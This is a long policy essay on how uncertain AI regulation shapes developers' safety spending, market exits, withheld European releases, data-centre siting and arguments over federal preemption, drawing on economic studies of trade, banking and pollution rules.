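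Federal law could set a much lower threshold. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that a draft bill would define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said that Anthropic wrote the draft. If it did, its motives are as hard to read as the oil companies' were, since a large developer might support wider rules because it worries about careless rivals or because the rules would cost those rivals more. The EU already uses 10²⁵, but it exempts developers from the extra duties if they show that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

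The exemption spares small developers the costs that large ones bear, but a developer can lose it by growing, even if the law stays the same. From 2028, a developer in Illinois will have 90 days after it first qualifies as large to hire an independent auditor. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to be qualified at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and many safety researchers lack experience of formal audits. A company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold may have to compete with OpenAI and Google for qualified auditors.

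### The disadvantages of being large

Officials with limited time tend to pursue famous companies, which can offset some of the advantages of size. France's data protection regulator first penalised websites for breaking cookie rules in December 2020, when it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Seven months later, it fined the website of the newspaper *Le Figaro* €50,000, according to Johnson and colleagues. Among AI developers, California chose to sue OpenAI over safeguards, and Anthropic has warned investors that regulators may treat it more harshly than less transparent competitors. The fall in AI-focused companies' shares after Biden's executive order was smaller when Shen excluded large firms, so investors may also expect regulators to focus on those firms.

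A small firm may also adapt more easily. If it has one product, it can withdraw a feature within days, while a company with forty products must check how the change affects each of them. A small firm can also delay compliance more freely. Suppose a rule changes three times before officials begin to enforce it. A large developer that adapts each time spends $15 million, while a small one that ignores the first two changes spends $5 million. The large developer could wait too, but it would run a greater risk of being the first company the regulator acts against.

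Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen think the opposite, that larger companies are probably better able to pivot. The disagreement may be partly about what "pivot" means. A small firm can abandon a plan more cheaply, while a large one can more easily fund two plans at once. Nobody has measured which of these advantages matters more for AI developers.

### What each outcome would mean for safety

Frequent rule changes are unlikely to drive out a frontier developer. New York's original threshold was based on a computing cost of at least $100 million for a frontier model, and a company that can train one can probably also afford $10 million a year for lawyers and new reporting systems. If rule changes did force some frontier developers out, the rest might feel less pressure to hurry. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms devote more of their resources to safety when the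 industry's resources are divided among fewer firms.

The firms most at risk are those that adapt other companies' models or sell testing tools. Johnson's (2024) review of the research found that more technology firms left the market and fewer entered after the GDPR. In Tsoy's model, competition encourages firms that adapt models or sell testing tools to invest in safety. A similar loss of firms in AI would weaken that competition, which could make everyday products less reliable. It might also leave frontier developers with fewer independent companies able to test their models.

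Concentration could also protect large developers that neglect safety. Websites turned towards Google and Facebook when the GDPR's demands were unclear, and the French regulator later fined both companies over their use of cookies. Customers could make the same mistake by assuming that a large AI developer is a safe one. Once most customers depend on two or three developers, they also have less power to punish a careless one by leaving.

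If exemptions favour smaller developers instead, risky models may come from companies with few legal duties. Revenue shows whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of what its models can do. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework. Distillation can also produce a highly capable model with far less computing power than the laws' threshold. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required a report to the legislature if the attorney general found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The report would have included a plan for managing that risk, but the attorney general could not have extended the law to those developers without new legislation.

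## Does uncertainty lead AI developers to move or to release products elsewhere?

A developer that cannot predict the rules in one place could try to escape them. Lobbyists often warn that AI companies will "leave", but leaving can mean any of five decisions, which differ in cost and in whether they free the company from the rules.

| Decision | Cost of changing it | Does the change escape the rule? |
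|---|---|---|
| Where the firm is incorporated | Low, mostly legal work | Hardly ever, because it changes company law and not AI law |
| Where its staff work | High, since many would not follow | Rarely |
| Where it trains models | High once a data centre exists, lower before | Only from local rules on matters such as land and power |
| Where it releases them | Lost sales, but easy to reverse | Usually, in that market |
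| Whose regulator it answers to | Medium, since it may have to move a regional headquarters | No, but a different official interprets it |

Many AI laws apply to any company that offers its product in a jurisdiction, wherever the company is based. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, even an American company that trained its model in Texas. A developer that moved its staff from San Francisco to Dubai but kept its European customers would pay for the move and still have the same duties under the Act.

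Moving is also a sunk investment, so uncertainty can keep a firm where it is. Suppose a move costs $100 million and saves $240 million if a state law survives, but nothing if a court strikes the law down. At even odds, moving now gains $20 million on average, while waiting for the ruling and moving only if the law survives gains $70 million. Withholding a product is easier to reverse, because the company can release it as soon as the rules become clear. If uncertainty affects where AI developers operate, it should therefore change where they release products long before it changes where they put their headquarters.

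### Evidence from trade and banking

Strict rules push some business elsewhere. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries where the cost of controlling pollution had risen most. For the 20 industries hit hardest, the rise in net imports that they attribute to regulation equals more than half of the total growth in trade.

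Earlier studies often found that pollution costs had little effect on trade, partly because the dirtiest industries tend to be the hardest to move. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found a significant effect once they allowed for this. AI developers can sell a model abroad without shipping anything, but they can't easily move a data centre or a thousand researchers.

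Banks can move money more easily than manufacturers can move factories. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) used data on lending from 26 countries to 120 and found strong evidence that banks transferred funds to countries with fewer regulations. The link was much stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well. Light regulation alone did not attract large flows, so a country that hopes to attract AI developers by having no AI law may fail if its courts are unreliable.

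Neither the trade study nor the banking study can show the effects of uncertainty, because both compare how strict rules are. A country with few banking rules would count as lightly regulated even if it changed them every year.

To isolate the effect of uncertainty, economists need a case in which the current rule hardly changes but its future becomes more secure. *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty* (Handley and Limão, 2015) models firms that must pay a sunk cost to start exporting, such as the cost of finding distributors. Uncertain trade policy makes them hold back, and a credible trade agreement can bring them into the market even where tariffs are already low. Handley and Limão tested the model on Portugal, which joined the European Community in 1986. Membership secured the low tariffs that Portuguese exporters already faced, and they attribute a large part of the predicted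 export growth to this greater security.

A second, even clearer case is US trade with China. Until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States decided every year whether to keep its ordinary tariffs on Chinese goods or return to the very high ones of the 1930 Smoot-Hawley Act. It always kept the ordinary ones, so ending the annual decision removed the threat of higher tariffs but changed little about the tariffs actually charged. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2013) estimates that removing the threat can explain 22% to 30% of Chinese exports to the United States after China joined.

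The studies separate unpredictability from the strictness of the rule in force, but not from the strictness that firms expected. Suppose exporters pay a 4% tariff and see a one-in-ten chance that it will jump to 34%. They expect to pay 7% on average, so removing the threat lowers the tariff they expect to 4% as well as removing the uncertainty. No study of AI developers has separated unpredictability from even the strictness of the rules in force.

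### Products withheld from Europe

The best data on AI releases come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to their release in the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, and most of the rest to causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

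When regulation delayed a release, it was mostly data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025 and were not enforceable until August 2026, after the study's data end. A delay could also affect only one way of using a model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached Europeans 71 days late as a consumer web app, but software developers in Europe could build on it from the same day as those in the US. A rule about the dangers of the model itself would probably have delayed both the app and developers' access.

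Britain and the EU have very similar data protection laws, so the gap between 11% and 7% probably doesn't come from differences in the laws themselves. GovAI thinks that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. The gap therefore probably reflects stricter enforcement as well as greater uncertainty.

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next Llama model able to handle images, audio and video, because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). By its own account, Meta had told EU regulators months in advance that it planned to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and had received little feedback. Regulators then ordered it to pause the training in June and later sent it dozens of questions. Meta still planned to launch the model in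 Britain, and complained that European regulators were taking much longer to interpret existing law.

The Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators as it ditches plans* reports that Meta worried authorities in other member states could step in and halt an approval, even though Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees the company for the whole EU. The analyst Nick Reiners told GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* that national authorities had reached slightly different conclusions about collecting training data from the web because the law is unclear on it.

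All four companies faced the same law, but Meta withheld or delayed the largest share of its models in the EU, about 26%. It had more at stake because it wanted to train on its own users' posts. Meta also lets anyone download its Llama models, and it cannot recall those copies, whereas a company can take a chatbot on its own servers offline in minutes. Waiting should therefore be more valuable for an open release, although GovAI does not test this explanation.

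Many European policymakers suspected that companies were slowing their launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, an American think tank. Companies replied that they were being prudent. Meta's later actions fit that explanation fairly well. In April 2025 it announced that it would train on Europeans' public posts after all, citing a joint opinion on AI training that the EU's data protection authorities had issued in December 2024. The law had not changed, and a company that was only bargaining would have wanted a looser one. But Meta also gained by complaining in public, and that same month it released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

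Apple's two delays had different causes. In 2024 it held back its Apple Intelligence features because of "regulatory uncertainties" about the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that makes the largest platforms open themselves to competitors, and released them about nine months after announcing the delay. In June 2026 it withheld a new version of its assistant, Siri AI, from European iPhones and iPads. By then Apple had its answer from regulators, who had accepted none of its proposals, according to its *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*. Europeans could still get Siri AI on Macs, which the EU has not designated under that law. The second delay therefore looks like a response to strict rules rather than uncertainty. It also looks partly like bargaining, since ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that each side blamed the other.

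Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that regulators' clarifications may have helped, which would match what Handley and Limão found among exporters. It also suggests that the companies had become more commercial, with better legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere.

A detailed law does not guarantee predictable treatment. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, a lawyer told City AM (*UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*) that the EU's AI framework had given businesses certainty, while Britain risked creating uncertainty. Yet developers had withheld fewer models from Britain than from the EU. The lawyer was talking about the AI Act, but developers had withheld models from the EU because of how officials applied an older law.

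### Threats to leave California

In August 2024 California was close to passing Senate Bill 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. OpenAI warned the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that the argument made no sense, because the bill would cover companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters.

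Bloomberg reported at the time that OpenAI had paused talks about more office space in San Francisco because of uncertainty about the state's rules. If true, this is a rare example of an AI developer postponing an investment for the reason Bernanke described. But the report relied on an anonymous source and appeared while OpenAI was lobbying against the bill, so the claim could also have been a way to apply pressure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, and OpenAI has since expanded in the city.

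A later episode was more clearly bargaining, where a threat to leave is useful even if nobody intends to carry it out. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as the state's attorney general examined the company's restructuring plan. OpenAI denied having any plans to leave. The next month, the attorney general agreed not to oppose the restructuring and announced that OpenAI had promised to stay.

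Companies that do move may have other reasons. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters to Texas, and blamed a California law about schools and gender identity. The following month he publicly supported Senate Bill 1047.

### Where developers build data centres

Energy and cost explain the location of data centres better than AI safety law does. OpenAI's first large Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas, where land is plentiful and electricity costs much less than in California. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced another in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The United Arab Emirates offered energy, money and government support.

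American policy did matter in Abu Dhabi. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before companies had to comply and about a week before the announcement. The reversal made building abroad easier, mainly because it removed a strict limit. Future policy remained uncertain, since the chips still needed American export licences. A developer that builds in the Gulf is therefore still exposed to policy changes in Washington, and also takes on the risk of changes in Abu Dhabi.

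### When the home government closes the border

The most sudden restriction on where a developer could offer its models came from the United States. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

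The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that, in return for a calmer relationship, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. It also said it would work with other companies on a common scale for rating "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back (Baran, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

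Anthropic withdrew because a strict order required it to, not because it had decided to sell elsewhere. Developers could not have planned for the order, which came without details of the security concern, and they now cannot be sure that their next model will stay on sale abroad. Moving staff or servers would not obviously help, because the order applied based on the user's nationality. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

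The episode could also weaken the business case for safeguards. Anthropic said that it, the American and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's protections before launch. Anthropic understood that the order was based on a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. If a government can withdraw a well-tested model on such grounds, testing protects the developer's revenue less than it seemed. But the model returned to the market through more testing, so the threat of another order also gives Anthropic a reason to keep testing.

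### The Brussels effect

Companies can also respond to a strict foreign rule by following it everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" because many firms apply EU standards to their products worldwide. In Bradford's account, it happens when a market is too large to give up, its regulators are able and willing to set strict rules, and the people the rules protect, usually consumers, cannot move. Selling one version worldwide must also cost less than making a separate one for Europe.

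Some safety work is much harder to vary by country than other safety work. A developer that tests whether a model can help make biological weapons tests it once, and the result applies everywhere. Protection of the model's weights is just as hard to vary, because a thief can copy them from wherever the protection is weakest. Incident forms, privacy settings and notices to users are easy to vary. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for much of the work that matters most in preventing a catastrophe. The AI Act requires some of this work, since developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks and secure the models.

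A foreign rule of this kind can protect safety work from a reversal at home. In the earlier example, the firm would lose 40 on its safety facility after a repeal, so at even odds of repeal the threshold for building at once was 20. Suppose an EU rule requires the same facility and has an 80% chance of surviving, and that either rule alone makes the facility worth building. The firm then loses from building early only if both rules disappear. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of that is 10%, and the threshold falls from 20 to 4.

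The EU can now enforce such a rule. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

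Several things could still limit the EU AI Act's effect on developers. A developer can withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did, if complying everywhere costs more than European sales are worth. The EU may soften its rules, and it has already postponed other parts of the Act. The US government could press companies not to comply, as the Justice Department did with truckmakers that had promised to follow California's standards. The Act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so it gives much less protection against a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally.

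There is little evidence yet of how strong the effect is for AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but all three had published safety frameworks before the code existed. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the AI Act. In the United States, the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. When a law copies companies' existing practices, their compliance shows little about the law's influence. It would be a better test if an American rule ended while the matching European one remained enforceable. Trump revoked Biden's AI order too early to provide that test, seven months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began.

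## Would more predictable rules raise spending on AI safety?

More predictable rules may lead AI developers to invest in safety sooner, but not in every case. Companies and think tanks often ask for such rules, and the economics of waiting seems to support them. Uncertainty about rules generally leads firms to delay investments they cannot undo, and some AI safety work is an investment of this kind. This argument leaves open how much safety the more predictable rules would require.

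### Testing the argument

There is fairly good evidence that firms delay investment when rules are uncertain. Gulen and Ion found that when policy uncertainty rose, investment fell more at firms with more sunk capital, and coal plants put off buying scrubbers while a court considered an emissions rule. But a firm gains by waiting only if it expects to learn something soon and loses little in the meantime.

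It is harder to say how much safety spending is sunk, because developers don't publish detailed enough budgets. Protecting model weights from theft involves large sunk costs, but the protection keeps most of its value even if the rule requiring it is dropped. Steadier rules should therefore matter most for work whose costs can't be recovered and that nobody would pay for without a rule. A long laboratory trial of whether a model helps people make biological weapons may be an example.

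Even for such work, settling the rules early can reduce protection. The safety facility in the earlier example costs 100 and is worth 180 to the firm if a rule survives and 60 if a court strikes it down, at even odds. If the rule stays in force during the case and a firm without the facility pays fines of 25 over the year, building now yields 20 on average and waiting yields 40 − 25 = 15, so the firm builds. If the court had ruled before the firm decided, the firm would have built only if the rule survived, which cuts the chance of getting the facility from 100% to 50%. Without the fines, the firm would wait, and an early ruling would bring the facility forward by a year whenever the rule survived. Earlier certainty also raised pollution in the simulation of the mercury standards.

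Predictable rules can also be weak. Suppose a strict rule would require 100 units of protection a year but has a 50% chance of surviving a court case that will end in a year. Developers wait for the ruling. A weak rule would require 30 units a year, and everyone expects it to last.

| Time from now | Total protection, weak but certain rule | Average total, strict but uncertain rule |
|---|---|---|
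| 1 year | 30 | 0 |
| 2 years | 60 | 50 |
| 3 years | 90 | 100 |
| 10 years | 300 | 450 |

After two and a half years, the strict rule has provided more protection on average. Someone who expects very dangerous models within two years, or who cannot accept a 50% chance of no protection, might still prefer the weak rule. But a lasting law that required only what developers already do would remove the uncertainty while adding almost nothing to safety. This could happen in the United States. CSIS thinks the states' experiments could provide a blueprint for a federal framework, and only the modest ones became law.

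### Why promises of stable rules are hard to believe

A government may sincerely promise a stable rule and later have good reason to break the promise, because the best policy changes once people have acted on the earlier one. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government tries to discourage people from building houses on a flood plain by saying it will not pay for flood defences there. People build anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist. A government may also be tempted to withdraw patent protection after an inventor has made something useful, since the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but inventors who expected to lose their patents would invent less.

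AI developers could invest less in safety if they doubt that a government will keep its promises or carry out its threats. A government might promise that a facility built to today's standard will satisfy the law for ten years. Once the developer has spent the money, the government gains by demanding a newer design at the developer's expense, and a developer that foresees this will build less. A government might also threaten to block any model without proper safeguards. If hospitals and public offices already depend on a developer's models, the developer may expect a waiver and skip the safeguards.

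After an election, a new government may break its predecessor's promise because it never agreed with the policy. This differs from time inconsistency, which would arise even if the same officials stayed in power forever. An independent regulator can help with time inconsistency by resisting short-term temptation, but support from both parties is more useful for protecting a policy from a change of government.

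### Protecting developers that invest early

Governments can also leave the rules open to change and protect the firms that invest early.

| Tool | Risk it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | A stricter rule makes existing safeguards worthless | Outdated safeguards stay in use |
| Safe harbour | Penalties or lawsuits despite meeting a published standard | Little legal reason to exceed the standard |
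| Cost-sharing | Loss of the investment after a repeal | Public money for work that developers had already planned |
| Procurement contract | Loss of demand for safer models after a repeal | Dependence on a supplier that may fall behind |
| Insurance | Very large claims after an accident | Less care by the insured developer |

Grandfathering lets existing equipment satisfy a new rule. In the earlier example, a stricter rule might later require a different design. If the old facility still counted under that rule, a delay cost of 10 would be enough to justify building at once, instead of 30. But this protection may last too long. American air-pollution law held new power plants to stricter standards than existing ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. AI changes faster than power plants do, so any such protection would probably need to expire after a year or two.

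A safe harbour shields a firm from penalties or lawsuits if it meets a published standard. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed that developers submit models for voluntary federal testing in exchange for protection from state AI laws. Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said those laws were creating uncertainty. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) says that compliance with a federal law should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. A safe harbour gives developers a clear target, but it could do harm while nobody knows which tests reliably find dangerous abilities, because a developer could pass a poor test and do no further safety work.

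In the facility example, the government could remove the firm's reason to wait either by granting it 40 towards the cost or by promising to pay it 40 if the rule is repealed. The promise would cost less, 20 on average rather than a certain 40, but the firm would have to trust a government that had just repealed the rule to pay. A later government could not easily take back the grant.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes sharing the cost of safety research through tax credits, modelled on the credit that the United States introduced in 1983 for rare-disease drugs. That credit changed how drug companies spent money they already had. Arbel thinks AI developers also have the resources but put too little of them into safety, and notes that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but later left the team with 1% to 2%.

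The main objection to subsidizing safety research is that officials may not be able to tell it from capability research. Arbel replies that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities and would gain little by diverting modest subsidies. But developers could still waste public money by claiming a tax credit for safety work they had already planned. If a 20% credit led a developer to raise its safety spending from $100 million to $110 million, the government would pay $22 million for $10 million of extra research.

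If the government contracts to buy models that meet a safety standard, developers have a buyer for safer models even if the safety rule is later dropped. Arbel suggests giving developers that lead on safety priority in federal purchasing, and cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as evidence of how much such purchasing matters. The dispute also shows how unreliable government demand can be, since the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A fixed-term contract with a penalty for early cancellation would be more reliable than a general promise of priority.

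Insurance can give a developer a reason to invest in safety that does not depend on safety rules, though it does not compensate the developer if those rules are repealed. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, and a safety measure reduces its yearly probability from 1% to 0.5%. An insurer that can measure this reduction could cut the premium by about $50 million a year. The developer would keep that saving after a repeal as long as courts still made it pay for harm.

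However, a firm may take less care when an insurer will pay for its accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' monitoring, pricing and conditions outweigh this problem. Insurance is likely to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent them. Liability alone may not do enough either, because a company with $20 billion in assets can pay for only a tenth of a $200 billion harm.

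Trout therefore recommends requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would jointly own one specialised insurer, and an insurer owned by a single developer would not satisfy the requirement. Critics point to cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the recommendation should be treated with some caution. The arrangement is unlikely to appear without a law, which Congress could repeal as easily as any other.

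### The case for rules that change

A rule written before anyone understands a technology may be wrong, and keeping it stable then prolongs the mistake. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that has built an AI system whose harm to society is uncertain. It can release the system to everyone, or first to a limited group to learn how harmful it is. The regulator should allow full release at once only if

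*u* − *i* ≥ (*N* + *χ*) × *e*

Here *u* is the system's value to a user, *i* is the expected harm to that user, and *e* is the expected harm that each additional user does to each person in society. *N* is the number of people, and *χ* is the weight given to that harm when it falls on the developer. Suppose *u* − *i* is $10, *e* is 2 cents, *N* is 1,000 and *χ* is 1. Each additional user then does about $20 of harm, so the regulator should insist on a limited test. An unregulated developer would compare the $10 with only its own 2 cents of harm and release the system to everyone.

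A tax equal to the damage would fix this if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk. But a developer that thinks its system is harmless expects to pay no tax, and the regulator cannot adjust the tax for the developer's beliefs because the developer could misstate them to pay less. Testing the system on a limited number of users works whatever the developer believes. The regulator sets the limit and, after seeing the results, approves or withdraws the system. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary test of this kind.

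In this model, the regulator makes no promise before the test about approval. This does no harm because the developer has already built the system and testing has no fixed cost. A developer that had to spend heavily on safety first might hold back, for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave, unless it knew what result would count as a pass. The policy also works only if the regulator can undo a release. If it can't, for example because anyone can download the model's weights, it has to allow or forbid release at the start.

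Gan finds that a regulator may lose little by committing early. Before knowing how well safety research works, the regulator in this model sets a constant rule for how a developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In the ten of Gan's 13 scenarios where safety research does not also advance capability, the probability of catastrophe under the chosen rule is within 0.28 percentage points of the probability under the best constant rule the regulator could have picked with full knowledge.

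When safety work does advance capability, the gap is 5.9 points in the main scenario and as much as 10.7 in its variants. The rule then delays progress less and costs customers less than the regulator expected, so the regulator could have required more safety work. This exception may be common in practice, since much safety work also makes models more useful.

Gan's comparison covers only constant rules, and a rule that changes on a known schedule does better than any of them. The main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the developer gives 5% of its computing power to safety. Requiring a constant share of about 15% reduces that chance to 57.7%. For the same loss to customers, a required share that starts at about 26% and returns to 5% once models reach a set level of capability reduces it to 52.1%, because early safety research protects more of the dangerous period. The developer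 can plan for this change because it knows what will trigger it. But Gan's model leaves out changes of government, so it cannot show what happens when developers doubt that the schedule will last.

### Changes by procedure and changes of government

Rules can respond to evidence and still be predictable if a published procedure sets out who may change them, on what grounds and with how much notice. A developer that knows a threshold will be reviewed each January, with changes taking effect a year later, can plan its spending around those dates. It could not plan this way around Biden's executive order on AI, because a new president could revoke the order at any time, and Trump did so less than 15 months after it was issued.

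Anthropic's framework proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers, after consulting industry, researchers and the public. It also suggests limits on the agency's power. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an independent evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophe. It might need a court's approval, and emergency orders would lapse unless a court upheld them within a set period. These limits would make it harder for a president to use the agency against a company he disliked, but they would also stop the agency from acting on its own judgement if an outside evaluator missed a danger.

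Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* likewise argues that penalties should not depend on "political whims", but it says the government should have the final say over standards. A published procedure cannot guarantee either outcome. Presidents appoint many agency heads, who can enforce a rule weakly without changing its text, and a legislature can rewrite the procedure.

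### Would one federal law help?

Supporters of federal preemption believe a single national law would make the rules stable. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws. In this view, experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating. A federal statute would also be harder to reverse than an executive order, because repealing it would normally require both houses of Congress and the president to agree.

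Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, replies that the cost of following several state laws is a "rounding error" for the rich companies that laws such as SB 53 cover. That seems right for frontier developers, so the case for preemption depends more on whether a federal law would last. If each of the three state laws had an independent 50% chance of repeal, a federal law that replaced them would need an 87.5% chance of survival to make it equally likely that some law would remain. Adding a federal law while keeping the state laws would be safer than relying on either alone.

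Attempts to preempt state AI laws have themselves made the rules less predictable. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that the Senate rejected a moratorium on these laws by 99 votes to 1, and that Trump then tried to limit them by executive order. The order gave several agencies until 11 March 2026 to act, but only the Justice Department met the deadline. In late June the Commerce Department still had not published its list of "onerous" state laws, so developers knew that the federal government objected to some laws but not which ones. In Colorado, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit two weeks after it began, and the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement.

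The wording of a federal law could prolong the uncertainty. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI. Just Security points out that courts have used a similar test for burdens on interstate commerce, but the White House means burdens on AI development and use, so past cases offer little guidance. Under the three-year preemption in the bipartisan House draft of June 2026, a safety facility that took two years to build would open with one year of preemption left. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would pair preemption with stricter rules, including a duty of care and a federal power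 to block unsafe models.

The main developers disagree about that power. The table draws on Anthropic's framework and on a comparison in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). The OpenAI entry also uses passages from OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

| Company | Government power over releases | State laws |
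|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe | Should stand unless a federal law is at least as strong as its own proposals |
| OpenAI | Mandatory federal testing, but no power to block | A federal law should eventually replace those on the same frontier risks |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | No explicit position on preemption |
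| Microsoft | A new regulator licenses models and data centres (2023 proposal) | Criticises the patchwork |
| Meta | No review before release, but early government access to partly trained models | None listed |

Anthropic's proposed law would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would close the gap in the state laws for well-funded laboratories with little revenue.

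OpenAI's position has changed a lot since 2025, when it proposed voluntary testing. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national requirements that can evolve with the technology, and for states to keep raising the bar until Congress acts. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism" because states would agree on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt. OpenAI also endorsed California bills it had previously declined to support, citing the recent jump in AI capabilities.

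Support from the largest developers could help a federal law survive. But they agree most on testing and disclosure, which many of them already do, and least on whether the government should be able to stop a release. Developers might therefore see that power, the most demanding part of a federal law, as the least likely to last.
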